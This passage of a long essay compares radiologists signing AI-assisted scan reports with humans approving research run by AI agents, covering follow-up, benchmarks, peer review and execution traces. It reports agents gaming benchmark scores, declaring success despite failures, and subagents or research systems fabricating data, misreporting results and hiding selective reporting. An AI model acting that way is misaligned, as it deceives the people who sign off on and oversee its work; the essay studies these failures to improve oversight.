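# Limits of the radiology analogy for human sign-off on automated AI research

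## How scan reports and agent-run studies get signed

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the body, such as X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Software has read some of these images alongside physicians since the late 1990s and now reads many of them very well, but a radiologist still signs nearly every report. In a sign-off like this, a named person approves a result that others then act on, and that person answers for it. Agent-run AI research has a similar arrangement. AI agents (programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) choose and perform most of the steps, from experiment design to write-up, and a person approves the result. People who expect humans to keep a place beside capable machines often point to radiology. How much we can learn about AI research from radiology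 depends on what the signer, the radiologist or researcher who approves the result, does in each case.

### From scan to signed report

A treating doctor orders the scan and a radiologic technologist takes it. Before any physician looks at it, software may sort the queue so that scans with a suspected bleed or clot go to the top. The review article *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a hospital deployment in which such sorting cut the average wait for a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes on CT scans that showed a clot in the lung. Once the radiologist opens the scan, software may mark suspicious spots, attach a confidence score, measure a tumour, or line the image up with an earlier one.

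The newest products also draft reports. Aidoc's First Read generates preliminary report text from chest X-rays, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given it a "breakthrough" designation, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In late November Harrison.ai announced the same status for software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports. The designation is meant to speed up a product's review and is not permission to sell it. The company's own release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports that 16% of designated devices have reached authorization. It also reports a pilot study in which a draft cut reporting time by 49%. That is the company's figure for a product still under investigation, but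 it suggests that the drafts are meant to save time.

The radiologist then checks the flags or the draft against the images and what is known about the patient, corrects any errors, and signs. The treating doctor reads the report and operates, prescribes, orders a biopsy or sends the patient home. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether each detection is real. According to Knowable Magazine, most of the machine's answers are correct, and the radiologist is there to catch the few that are not. A handful of products work without a radiologist, under narrow conditions.

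### From research question to approved study

Agent-run research has no standard workflow yet. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage. The stages run from generating an idea, through reading the literature and running experiments, to writing the manuscript. This definition includes agents that only propose ideas, but the studies relevant to a comparison with radiology are those in which agents do nearly all of the research.

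Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe one such workflow in detail. People did the first part. They picked ten unwanted behaviours of language models, among them deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief), chose the benchmarks that measure each behaviour, and wrote the rules. From there the work passed to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and went like this:

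1. Four agents surveyed the literature on the behaviour in question.
2. Five others, working in parallel, each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and approved it or turned it down. One rule was that no benchmark data could go into training.
4. The agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate evaluator scored it.
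5. The score went onto a leaderboard that all five agents could see, and each agent began again, for up to 48 hours.

A search of this kind ended with roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues require the short papers because the agents produce far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. A person who wants to approve the outcome therefore starts from a leaderboard and documents that the agents wrote. In radiology, a patient has one scan and gets one report on it, so no one selects the best result from many. Ding and colleagues list choosing a result after the fact from many attempts as one reason a finished manuscript may not contain a discovery.

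Approval can lead to a wider range of outcomes in automated research than in medicine, including publication. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that goes from idea to finished paper. Its developers submitted AI-written papers to peer review but decided beforehand to withdraw all of them, whatever the reviewers thought, to avoid setting a precedent before the field had agreed on norms. People still made the final decision about publication, but they made it before there was anything to judge.

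More research may also build on the result. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked from a written brief to find better neural-network designs. It kept a log with one entry per hypothesis and wrote the synthesis of the results. The study had no budget for repeating every accepted hypothesis with different random starting values, so later phases may have built on some results that came from a single lucky run.

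Approved results can also be used to train a model. Chen and colleagues tried this on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which came close to the released model's scores on the ten behaviours after only about 2,400 training examples. This experiment covered only those behaviours, but few steps separate an agent's finding from a model that people use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a more ambitious plan, in which agents run the safety experiments on an AI and their results are the basis for deciding whether it is safe. A mistaken approval there could lead researchers to trust a dangerous system.

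A person still signs the result. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which reports on agents that ran studies with human participants, holds that accountability for a submission must rest with one or more identifiable human authors. It also asks publishers to distinguish real accountability from "superficial human attestation". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises a similar concern about nominal approvers at the end of an automated process, and says that a real approver needs adequate information, time, authority and competence. The main question for the comparison with radiology is whether someone who signs agent-run research can have these things.

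### Hinton's prediction and what followed

Radiology comes up in these arguments because of a remark from 2016. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning (the technique behind most current AI), told a machine learning conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared the radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff. Later accounts usually say he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Data Skeptic gives a slightly more careful wording, in which he said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists in five years, and "it might be ten years".

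The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls no pushback from the other researchers on stage. He separates Hinton's remark into a forecast that software would take over the diagnostic task, which was within Hinton's expertise, and advice about how many doctors to train, which depends on many other things. Hinton has since retreated along roughly these lines. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

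The advice was bad. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, reports that in 2025 American radiology had a record 1,208 residency positions, vacancy rates at an all-time high, and an average income of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. According to Fortune (2026), radiologists' caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools have made imaging cheaper and faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all occupations, according to a CNN article reposted by GRASP Lab as *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). The article also notes that executives at Davos and a White House paper on AI had both used radiology as an example within a month.

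The software spread over the same period. By February 2026, 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had approved were for radiology. The number of products overstates how much of the work they cover. Mousa (2025) observed that most models look for a single finding in a single type of image, and that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60% of them. A 2024 estimate put the share of radiologists using any AI at 48%. The draft-report systems are meant to cover more than one finding, but they are too new for their effect to appear in the employment figures. Not everyone expects the employment growth to last. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, suggested that AI could replace a great many radiologists if regulators allowed it. Hu (2026), a radiology resident with ten years in AI engineering, disagreed and expected physicians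 to have a pivotal role for "the next 10-20 years".

### What it means to read a scan well

Four terms are needed to say how good a reader is, whether the reader is a person or a program.

- *Ground truth* is what was actually the case, as something other than the judgment under test establishes it. If a radiologist calls a breast lump cancer, a biopsy supplies the ground truth.
- The *base rate* is the share of cases that contain the thing looked for. If 10 of 1,000 women at a screening have cancer, the base rate is 1%.
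- *Sensitivity* is the share of bad cases that the reader catches. A reader who spots 8 of those 10 cancers has a sensitivity of 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of good cases that the reader correctly passes. If the same reader clears 891 of the 990 women without cancer, specificity is 90%.

The terms carry over to research if a "bad case" is a flawed study, meaning one with an error serious enough to change its main conclusion.

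Sensitivity and specificity have to be read together, since a reader who called every scan cancer would have perfect sensitivity and no specificity. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* gives both figures from a study of prostate MRI in which 61 readers assessed 360 examinations. With AI assistance, at one standard cut-off for suspicion, their sensitivity to clinically significant cancer rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. The readers still flagged about half of the scans without such cancer. Software alone often does better than radiologists on benchmarks, but Mousa reports that its performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital whose data were not used to develop it.

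### The inference from radiology to AI research

Set out in steps, the argument under test is this:

1. Machines read many kinds of scan as well as radiologists do, or better.
2. A radiologist must nevertheless look at the scan and sign the report.
3. So the human role in radiology has survived machines that can do the reading.
4. Agent-run research is like radiology in the respects that matter: machines do the work and a person signs.
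5. So the human role in AI research will survive too.

Premise 3 is slippery, because "survived" can mean two things. It can mean that radiologists still have jobs, or it can mean that their look at the scan still catches what the software gets wrong. Pay and vacancy figures support the first and hardly touch the second. There are also other reasons why the jobs remain. The law requires the signature in most cases, and radiologists do a good deal besides reading: Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which image interpretation took only 36% of their time. (A reader of her article objected that the total includes meals and hands-on procedures, so the share for a typical scan reader is probably higher.)

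Langlotz argues in Knowable Magazine that radiologists will survive in the second sense, meaning that their review will still catch errors. Suppose software finds 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists find 90%. He says the radiologist is still worth having because a person will find some of the 5% that the software missed. The numbers are hypothetical, and the argument works only if the two miss different nodules. This kind of survival is the one that matters for research sign-off, because a lab could employ approvers for years without their catching any errors.

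On premise 4, several people have generalized from radiology to other work. Mousa thinks many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs resemble it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a comment that Willison reposted, says that he knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, and that the workforce is growing anyway. He suspects that most people could not break their own job into tasks whose automation would automate the whole job. Gans argues that radiology was the job most clearly at risk and is doing well, so other jobs should be safer than people feared. That reasoning applies to AI researchers only if their work is no more exposed to automation than reading scans, which is hard to assume when agents already write the code and run the experiments. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, rejects the generalization, mainly on legal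 grounds.

None of these writers discusses approving agent-run studies. Comparisons with AI research are mostly made in passing, and the closest comes from a neighbouring specialty. In *Research with AI Agents*, written for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) note that a pathologist must validate an AI's output before clinical use, and they want researchers to vouch for agents' results in the same spirit. They expect the shift from doing the work to overseeing it to reach research before the clinic, since almost every research step is already digital. But they think only someone able to check a result can bear responsibility for it, and that the records agents leave are usually too long for a person to review.

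So premise 4 needs more support than a general likeness between two kinds of signature. The likeness can be tested on five points: whether the signer later learns if the result was right, what the signer can see without relying on the machine, how often errors occur, whether those errors are of a kind that reviewers tend to miss, and what legal consequences the signature carries.

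## Finding out later whether the signed result was right

Later feedback is the first of the five points because the other four depend on it. We can't tell how often signers err, or whether a second reader helps, unless we eventually learn which signed results were wrong. Radiologists do learn this for some kinds of scan, usually after a delay. AI research has firmer checks than radiology for some claims and much weaker ones for others.

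### How radiology learns of its errors

When a radiologist reports a suspicious lump in a breast, the patient normally has a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle and a pathologist looks at it under a microscope. If the patient then has surgery, the pathologist can examine the whole lump. For a less suspicious finding, the doctor may order another scan months later to see whether the spot has grown.

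Normal reports are harder to check, since a woman with a clear mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) has no reason to have a biopsy. If the radiologist missed a cancer, the error is discovered only when she or her doctor notices a sign of it. Many countries keep a registry of cancers diagnosed in the whole population, and a screening programme can find later diagnoses among its participants by matching their names against it. Cancers found after a clear screen and before the next round are called interval cancers, and counting them is the closest a programme can get to counting the cancers it missed.

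The *reference standard* in a study of diagnosis is the method used to determine whether each diagnosis was right. In breast screening, it is biopsy for the women whom radiologists call back and a year or more of follow-up for everyone else.

A US federal regulation implementing the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 (21 CFR 900.12(f)) requires every mammography facility to run a "medical outcomes audit". The facility follows up each positive mammogram, tries to get the pathology result, and compares it with what the radiologist wrote. It must do this at least once every 12 months, both for each radiologist and for the whole group. Since September 2024 the audit has also had to include the cancer detection rate, the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) and the positive predictive value (the share of positive readings that turned out to be cancer).

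The rule requires less follow-up on missed cancers. If a facility learns that a woman it once scanned has since developed breast cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms. It does not have to search for these cases, so a patient who moves away or changes hospitals may never enter the audit. Mammography is also an exception, as no similar federal rule covers chest X-rays or brain scans.

### What follow-up made possible in Sweden

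In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram independently. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that procedure or one in which software analyzed the images first. In the AI arm, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also gave the radiologists decision support during reading.

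The investigators planned three analyses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. The difference in detection just missed statistical significance, so the investigators concluded only that detection had not declined. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives clearer later results of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading for the radiologists.

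A higher detection rate does not prove that the reading got better, because the software might be finding slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone. The panel thought this unlikely, since most of the extra cancers were small but invasive. A better test is whether fewer women are diagnosed with cancer after a clear screen (interval cancers), which the investigators had to wait to measure. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (The Lancet, January 2026). Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the other arm, a statistically significant difference, while specificity was 98.5% in both. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

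A rough count of interval cancers shows why one result was significant and the other was not. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women found at screening in the AI arm were 80.5% of the total, there were about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000. The same calculation gives about 1.8 in the other arm. With some 53,000 women in each arm, that is roughly 82 women with interval cancers against 94, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

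Sensitivity therefore rose mostly because screening found more cancers, and only a little because fewer surfaced afterwards. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, the 80.5% overstates the software's performance. The trial was designed to test whether the AI arm was any worse, and the result is reassuring, since radiologists did far less reading and there was no sign that more cancers were missed. But even with 106,000 women and years of follow-up, the trial could not show that AI reduces the misses that matter most.

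### Where radiology's ground truth runs out

The most familiar weakness in these figures is *verification bias*, which arises when the reading under test determines who gets the reference test. For example, a reader might spot 8 cancers among 1,000 women, 10 of whom have the disease. If only the women the reader flags have a biopsy, the records show 8 cancers, all of them caught, for a sensitivity of 100%. If one of the two missed cancers is found during follow-up, the figure drops to 8 out of 9, or 89%. Nobody can calculate the true sensitivity, 80%, until the other missed cancer is found too.

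The bias can change which software looks better. *Performance across different versions*, a Norwegian study, compared an older and a newer version of the same program on past mammograms. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Judged on those cancers alone, it was clearly better. But both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers, the ones that radiologists had passed. The result on interval cancers matters more to a hospital, which would want a second reader mainly to catch cancers that its radiologists pass.

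*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal in which software reads every examination first and a radiologist reads only those it rates as high-risk. This approach could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The 2.7% is a share of cancers people had already found, so it cannot include any that everyone missed.

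Measured accuracy also depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The first radiologist to read each scan had a sensitivity of 43.7%, and the software 54.1%. German screening catches about 70% to 72% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. German programmes use two readers, which explains part of the gap. But the 39 months also include the next British screening round, so some of the tumours the study counts as missed were probably tiny or absent on the day of the scan.

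Not every interval cancer is the result of a mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and agreed on a verdict for each. They judged 41% to be true negatives, with nothing to find on the earlier scan, and only 17% to be missed cancers. The rest showed minimal signs, some significant and some not. The reviewers knew that each woman had developed cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see. A radiologist who learns of an interval cancer therefore often can't tell whether a careful colleague would have caught it.

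Outside cancer screening, there is less feedback on whether a report was right. A patient treated for suspected pneumonia may recover whether or not the X-ray report was correct, and nobody takes a tissue sample to check. Studies of such findings often use the agreed opinion of several radiologists as the reference standard, which only tests one judgment against others. Radiologists disagree often enough that German screening, which uses two independent readers, may also need a consensus conference or an arbitrator, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes. Even a biopsy can be wrong, since the needle can miss the tumour and pathologists can disagree about a borderline sample.

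Even so, for a good share of signed mammography reports, valuable evidence arrives later that does not depend on the signer's opinion. In the United States, the facility must show this evidence to the person who signed.

### A ladder of checks for research claims

Research claims vary much more than scans do in how well anyone can check them. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks on an eight-rung ladder. A check ranks higher if passing it is stronger evidence that the claim is true, and if an agent would find it harder to pass with a wrong claim.

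| Rung | Check | Typical use | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | Whether the formal statement matches the informal claim |
| 2 | Tests that run | Coding agents | Whether a right answer came from a wrong mechanism |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Robotic laboratories | What the measurement means |
| 4 | Cited sources | Literature reviews | Whether the sources support the conclusion |
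| 5 | Learned or proxy score | Automated optimization | Whether the agent gamed the score |
| 6 | Expert judgment | Human review of agents' work | Whether the expert saw the faulty part |
| 7 | Agreement among agents | Teams of agents | Whether the agents share a blind spot |
| 8 | A model's own opinion | Models that grade outputs | Nearly everything |

On this ladder, a biopsy would be on the third rung, because it is a physical measurement that someone still has to interpret, and a panel of radiologists would be on the sixth. The confidence score that software attaches to a suspicious spot would be near the bottom, because it is a program's estimate of its own reliability. Ding and colleagues warn that the score can be wrongly high when a case is unlike the training data, and that the score alone does not reveal the error.

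Radiology has no equivalent of a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument written in a formal language and accepts the proof only if each step follows. Lean is one of the best known. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes the November 2026 announcement of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. A person who signs off on such a proof does not have to follow the argument or trust the model that found it. The signer has to confirm that the few lines of Lean stating the theorem say what mathematicians mean by it, and that the proof brings in no extra assumptions. The signer does not have to wait, as a radiologist may, for follow-up that could reveal a missed case years later.

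A human still has to compare the formal statement with the informal one, and Lean can't help with that. This is easy for a famous conjecture, since many people know exactly what it says. For a new claim about, say, the safety of a training method, finding a formal statement that captures what people care about may take most of the effort.

Ding and colleagues also stress that the ladder ranks checks, not whole studies. One paper can contain a theorem that Lean has verified, an experiment that anyone can rerun, and an interpretation that rests on the model's opinion. They see a recurring failure in which people trust the weakest part because the strongest is credible. A signature invites this mistake because it covers the whole document. Their survey finds that most research by language-model agents depends on checks from the fourth rung down, and that the strongest checks belong to fields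 such as theorem proving, where few of these agents work.

### When success is a measured number

A good deal of AI research does have a number to improve, and the study by Chen and colleagues is a useful case because they worked hard to make the number mean something. Their agents, as described earlier, looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small language models. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

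closed share = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model tells the truth in 60% of test cases before training and 80% after, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so a method that worked very well on two benchmarks but closed none of the gap on a third scored zero.

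The benchmarks hidden from the agents are the most interesting part of the study for a comparison with radiology. Each failure had one that nobody showed or mentioned to the agents, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so those scores no longer gave a clean test of the chosen method. They had kept another test in reserve, an automated audit called Petri that stages conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on Petri in almost every condition, and the gains also held in models up to 4.7 times larger.

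These hidden tests partly serve the same purpose as interval cancers in screening, because they show how a result holds up in cases that were not used to produce it. They are also much faster, since a training run took half an hour and the Swedish investigators needed years.

But a biopsy tests for cancer directly, while a benchmark for deception tests behavior in situations that someone chose to represent deception. In one of the study's side experiments, agents improved their score on a single benchmark, but the improvement did not carry over to others. Using several benchmarks is better than using one, but the measurement is still indirect. Some benchmarks apply a fixed rule, while others use a language model to grade free-form answers, so part of the final score rests on much weaker evidence. Some agents also tried to raise their scores without improving their methods. Chen and colleagues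 excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

The study also compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of search on average. Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a fair contest. The researchers got one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores and so is somewhat too high. Still, someone who signs off on one of these methods has much better evidence than a radiologist has on the day of a scan. The signer has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

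### Open-ended research and its judges

Many research questions have no such number. Other researchers have to judge whether an experiment was worth running, or whether its result supports the paper's main claim, and they usually do so through peer review.

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested how consistent its reviewers were by giving a set of submissions to two separate committees. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures are consistent with each other. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and about half of those are the same, each accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects, so they disagree on about 25. Committees that chose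 their 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but a single acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

Two radiologists can also disagree about a mammogram, but follow-up may later show which of them was right. Conferences have no routine equivalent. Years later, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, compared reviewers' scores with citations and found no correlation among accepted papers. However, citations are a poor measure of truth, since a wrong paper can attract many of them.

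Kirgis and colleagues wanted a more demanding judge than a conference reviewer who spends a few hours on a paper, so they ran what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the result. The paper's own authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The evaluation used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to GPUs.

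The agents handled the engineering without help, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Both papers still clearly failed, with the personas paper scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. One grader called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

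Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the work, had their own preferred answer to the question, and were coauthors of the evaluation. A further run on the personas or table question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same failings, so bad luck with one model is a less likely explanation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees. That is a different test, but it gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

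The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both papers were bad, however, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. In radiology terms, the sensitivity looks fine but the specificity is unknown. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point. One outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

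The graders rated their certainty at 4 and 5 out of 5, which is encouraging for a signer. People can recognize bad open-ended research when they know the question very well. But these graders had already spent months answering the question themselves, and a lab presumably hands a question to agents to avoid that work.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

People also approve research at the start, when they pick which proposals deserve time and computing power. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test how well models do this for AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

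Before the discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences people said they held strongly. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. On these pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, and most other models performed close to chance.

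The 77% figure, which is the ground truth here, comes from a set that Baig and colleagues filtered for agreement, so researchers would agree less on an ordinary pair of proposals. Filtering is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, because a model can hardly be right or wrong about a question that splits the experts, but it means that the cases with an answer key are the easiest ones. Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal the first time. Others were real differences over whether a technique would work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

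A panel can also agree on the wrong answer. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which did better, and *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites research in which judgments of ideas often flipped after someone tried the ideas. Its own benchmark takes points in completed agent runs where the agent had more than one option, asks a model to choose, and marks the choice against the outcome the run later recorded. This is closer to a biopsy than a panel's opinion is, but it only works for tasks that produce a recorded outcome.

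*IdeaTaste* (2026) judges AI-written research proposals against what researchers went on to do. It compares more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI with the papers that the research community produced, and finds that the AI agents fall well short, more in their concrete approaches than in their choice of direction. A community can be wrong about what to pursue, in which case a good but unfashionable idea would count against the model. To check for this, experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so they were probably not good ideas that the community had overlooked. But this check relies on expert opinion, which is on the sixth rung.

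### Carlsmith's argument about what can be evaluated

How much of this matters for AI safety depends on what kind of research the agents do. In an essay on automating alignment research (research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first, which he calls "number go up", has a clear number to improve, and includes the methods in Chen and colleagues' study. The second is what he calls normal science, such as biology or physics, where people ask whether an experiment was well run and whether a hypothesis fits the data. He includes mathematics here too. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where nobody can run a test before they have to decide, so they can only think and argue.

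He argues, roughly, that to automate a kind of work safely, people need to tell good output from bad, both to train the AI and to trust it. They have a strong record of doing this in normal science because experiments and mathematics keep correcting them. Their record is much weaker in conceptual fields, where disagreements go on for generations. Most experimental work on alignment is like normal science, but some alignment research is conceptual, including work on threats that don't exist yet and the overall argument that a given system is safe. He therefore sees good reason for optimism about automating the experimental part, and much less for the conceptual part.

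Carlsmith himself describes one reply, that this problem isn't special to alignment. Companies want to automate drug discovery and business strategy, and research that makes AI more capable also involves judgments that no benchmark settles. If evaluation is hard in all these fields, the difficulty will slow them down too, and a great deal of money will go into solving it. Alignment researchers could then use the solutions.

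Carlsmith accepts this up to a point. He worries that the solutions may come too late if companies automate AI research first and get to biology only when the systems are already dangerous. He also thinks that mistakes elsewhere tend to be less serious, since a failed training run can be repeated, but there may be no chance to correct a wrong assurance of safety. The reply helps least with conceptual work, where there is less to learn from the other sciences. For that work, he also proposes using automated experimental research to improve evaluation methods. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who had missed them can find them with AI help.

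The reply is convincing for experimental alignment research, but it supports sign-off less than it may seem to. Carlsmith's claim that people are good at evaluating science rests on a record built up over many years, as other laboratories repeated experiments and dropped ideas that failed. The NeurIPS experiments measured how well reviewers evaluate science in the few weeks before a decision, and the reviewers did much worse. A signer is in the same position as those reviewers. The reliability that people associate with science comes largely from what happens after approval, just as a screening programme's misses are found in the years after the scan. If agents produce new studies, and others build on them, faster than anyone repeats the old ones, the signer loses much of that benefit.

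Finding out later whether conceptual work was right is even harder. The argument that a new AI system is safe to use draws on many experiments, some of them well checked, but Carlsmith regards putting them together as at least partly a conceptual task. Approving this argument is also the sign-off with the most at stake. If the person who signs it is wrong, the first clear evidence may be the accident that the argument was supposed to rule out.

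## What the signer can check without relying on the machine

If evidence of an error may arrive years later or not at all, the signer has to rely on what they can check when they sign. A radiologist has the same images as the software and can form a separate opinion by reading them without its marks. For a mammogram, this can take less than a minute. A person who signs off on agent-run research, however, usually starts from a report written by the agent under review.

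### The scan and the trace

The closest thing to a scan in agent-run research is the *trace*, the full record of what an agent did, including its code, commands, runs and discarded attempts. A signer who reads the trace doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. But a trace is weaker evidence than a scan, because it covers only the experiments the agent chose to run, on the data it chose. A mammogram still shows the parts of the breast that the software did not flag, whereas a trace has no results from an important experiment that the agent skipped.

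Programmers already have a version of this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who has a short list of code changes and a set of passing tests, but who may be unable to tell whether a second run would give the same result or whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters. Nobody inspects the whole of a large codebase, so the evidence a reviewer needs exists only if someone arranged to record it.

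It is unclear how far a signer can trust the agent's own account. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an attempt to take four research ideas from hypothesis to paper with six agents. Three of the ideas failed, and agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. Those agents ran on older models. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code from their two runs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. They did find five cases in which a subagent, a helper given part of the main agent's work, made up or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers and caught all five, but someone who read only the finished papers would not have known about them.

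### Code, seeds and logs

Ding and colleagues counted what developers of research agents make available for inspection. Of the 24 runnable systems in their sample, 20 (83%) released code and 17 (71%) released prompts, but only 9 (38%) released seeds or execution traces. A seed fixes a program's random choices so that a run can be repeated. Without seeds or traces, an outsider who runs the code and gets a different score can't tell whether something was wrong or the random choices just came out differently. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code still runs, so the 83% may overstate how many systems a reviewer could run.

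These figures describe what outsiders get. A lab that runs its own agents can save every seed and log, and its signer then has the records but not enough time to read them.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out research and write it up. They invented a task, learning a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have met it in training. Both systems sometimes made up data or used only part of the data supplied, and didn't mention this in the papers they wrote. Both also chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data, which makes the reported scores too high.

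Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such problems. Given only the finished paper, it classified cases correctly 51% of the time, which is about chance if half the cases were flawed. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but still wrong about one case in four. A person with the same files and one afternoon might gain less from them, because a model can read a long log in minutes.

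### Faults that the output does not reveal

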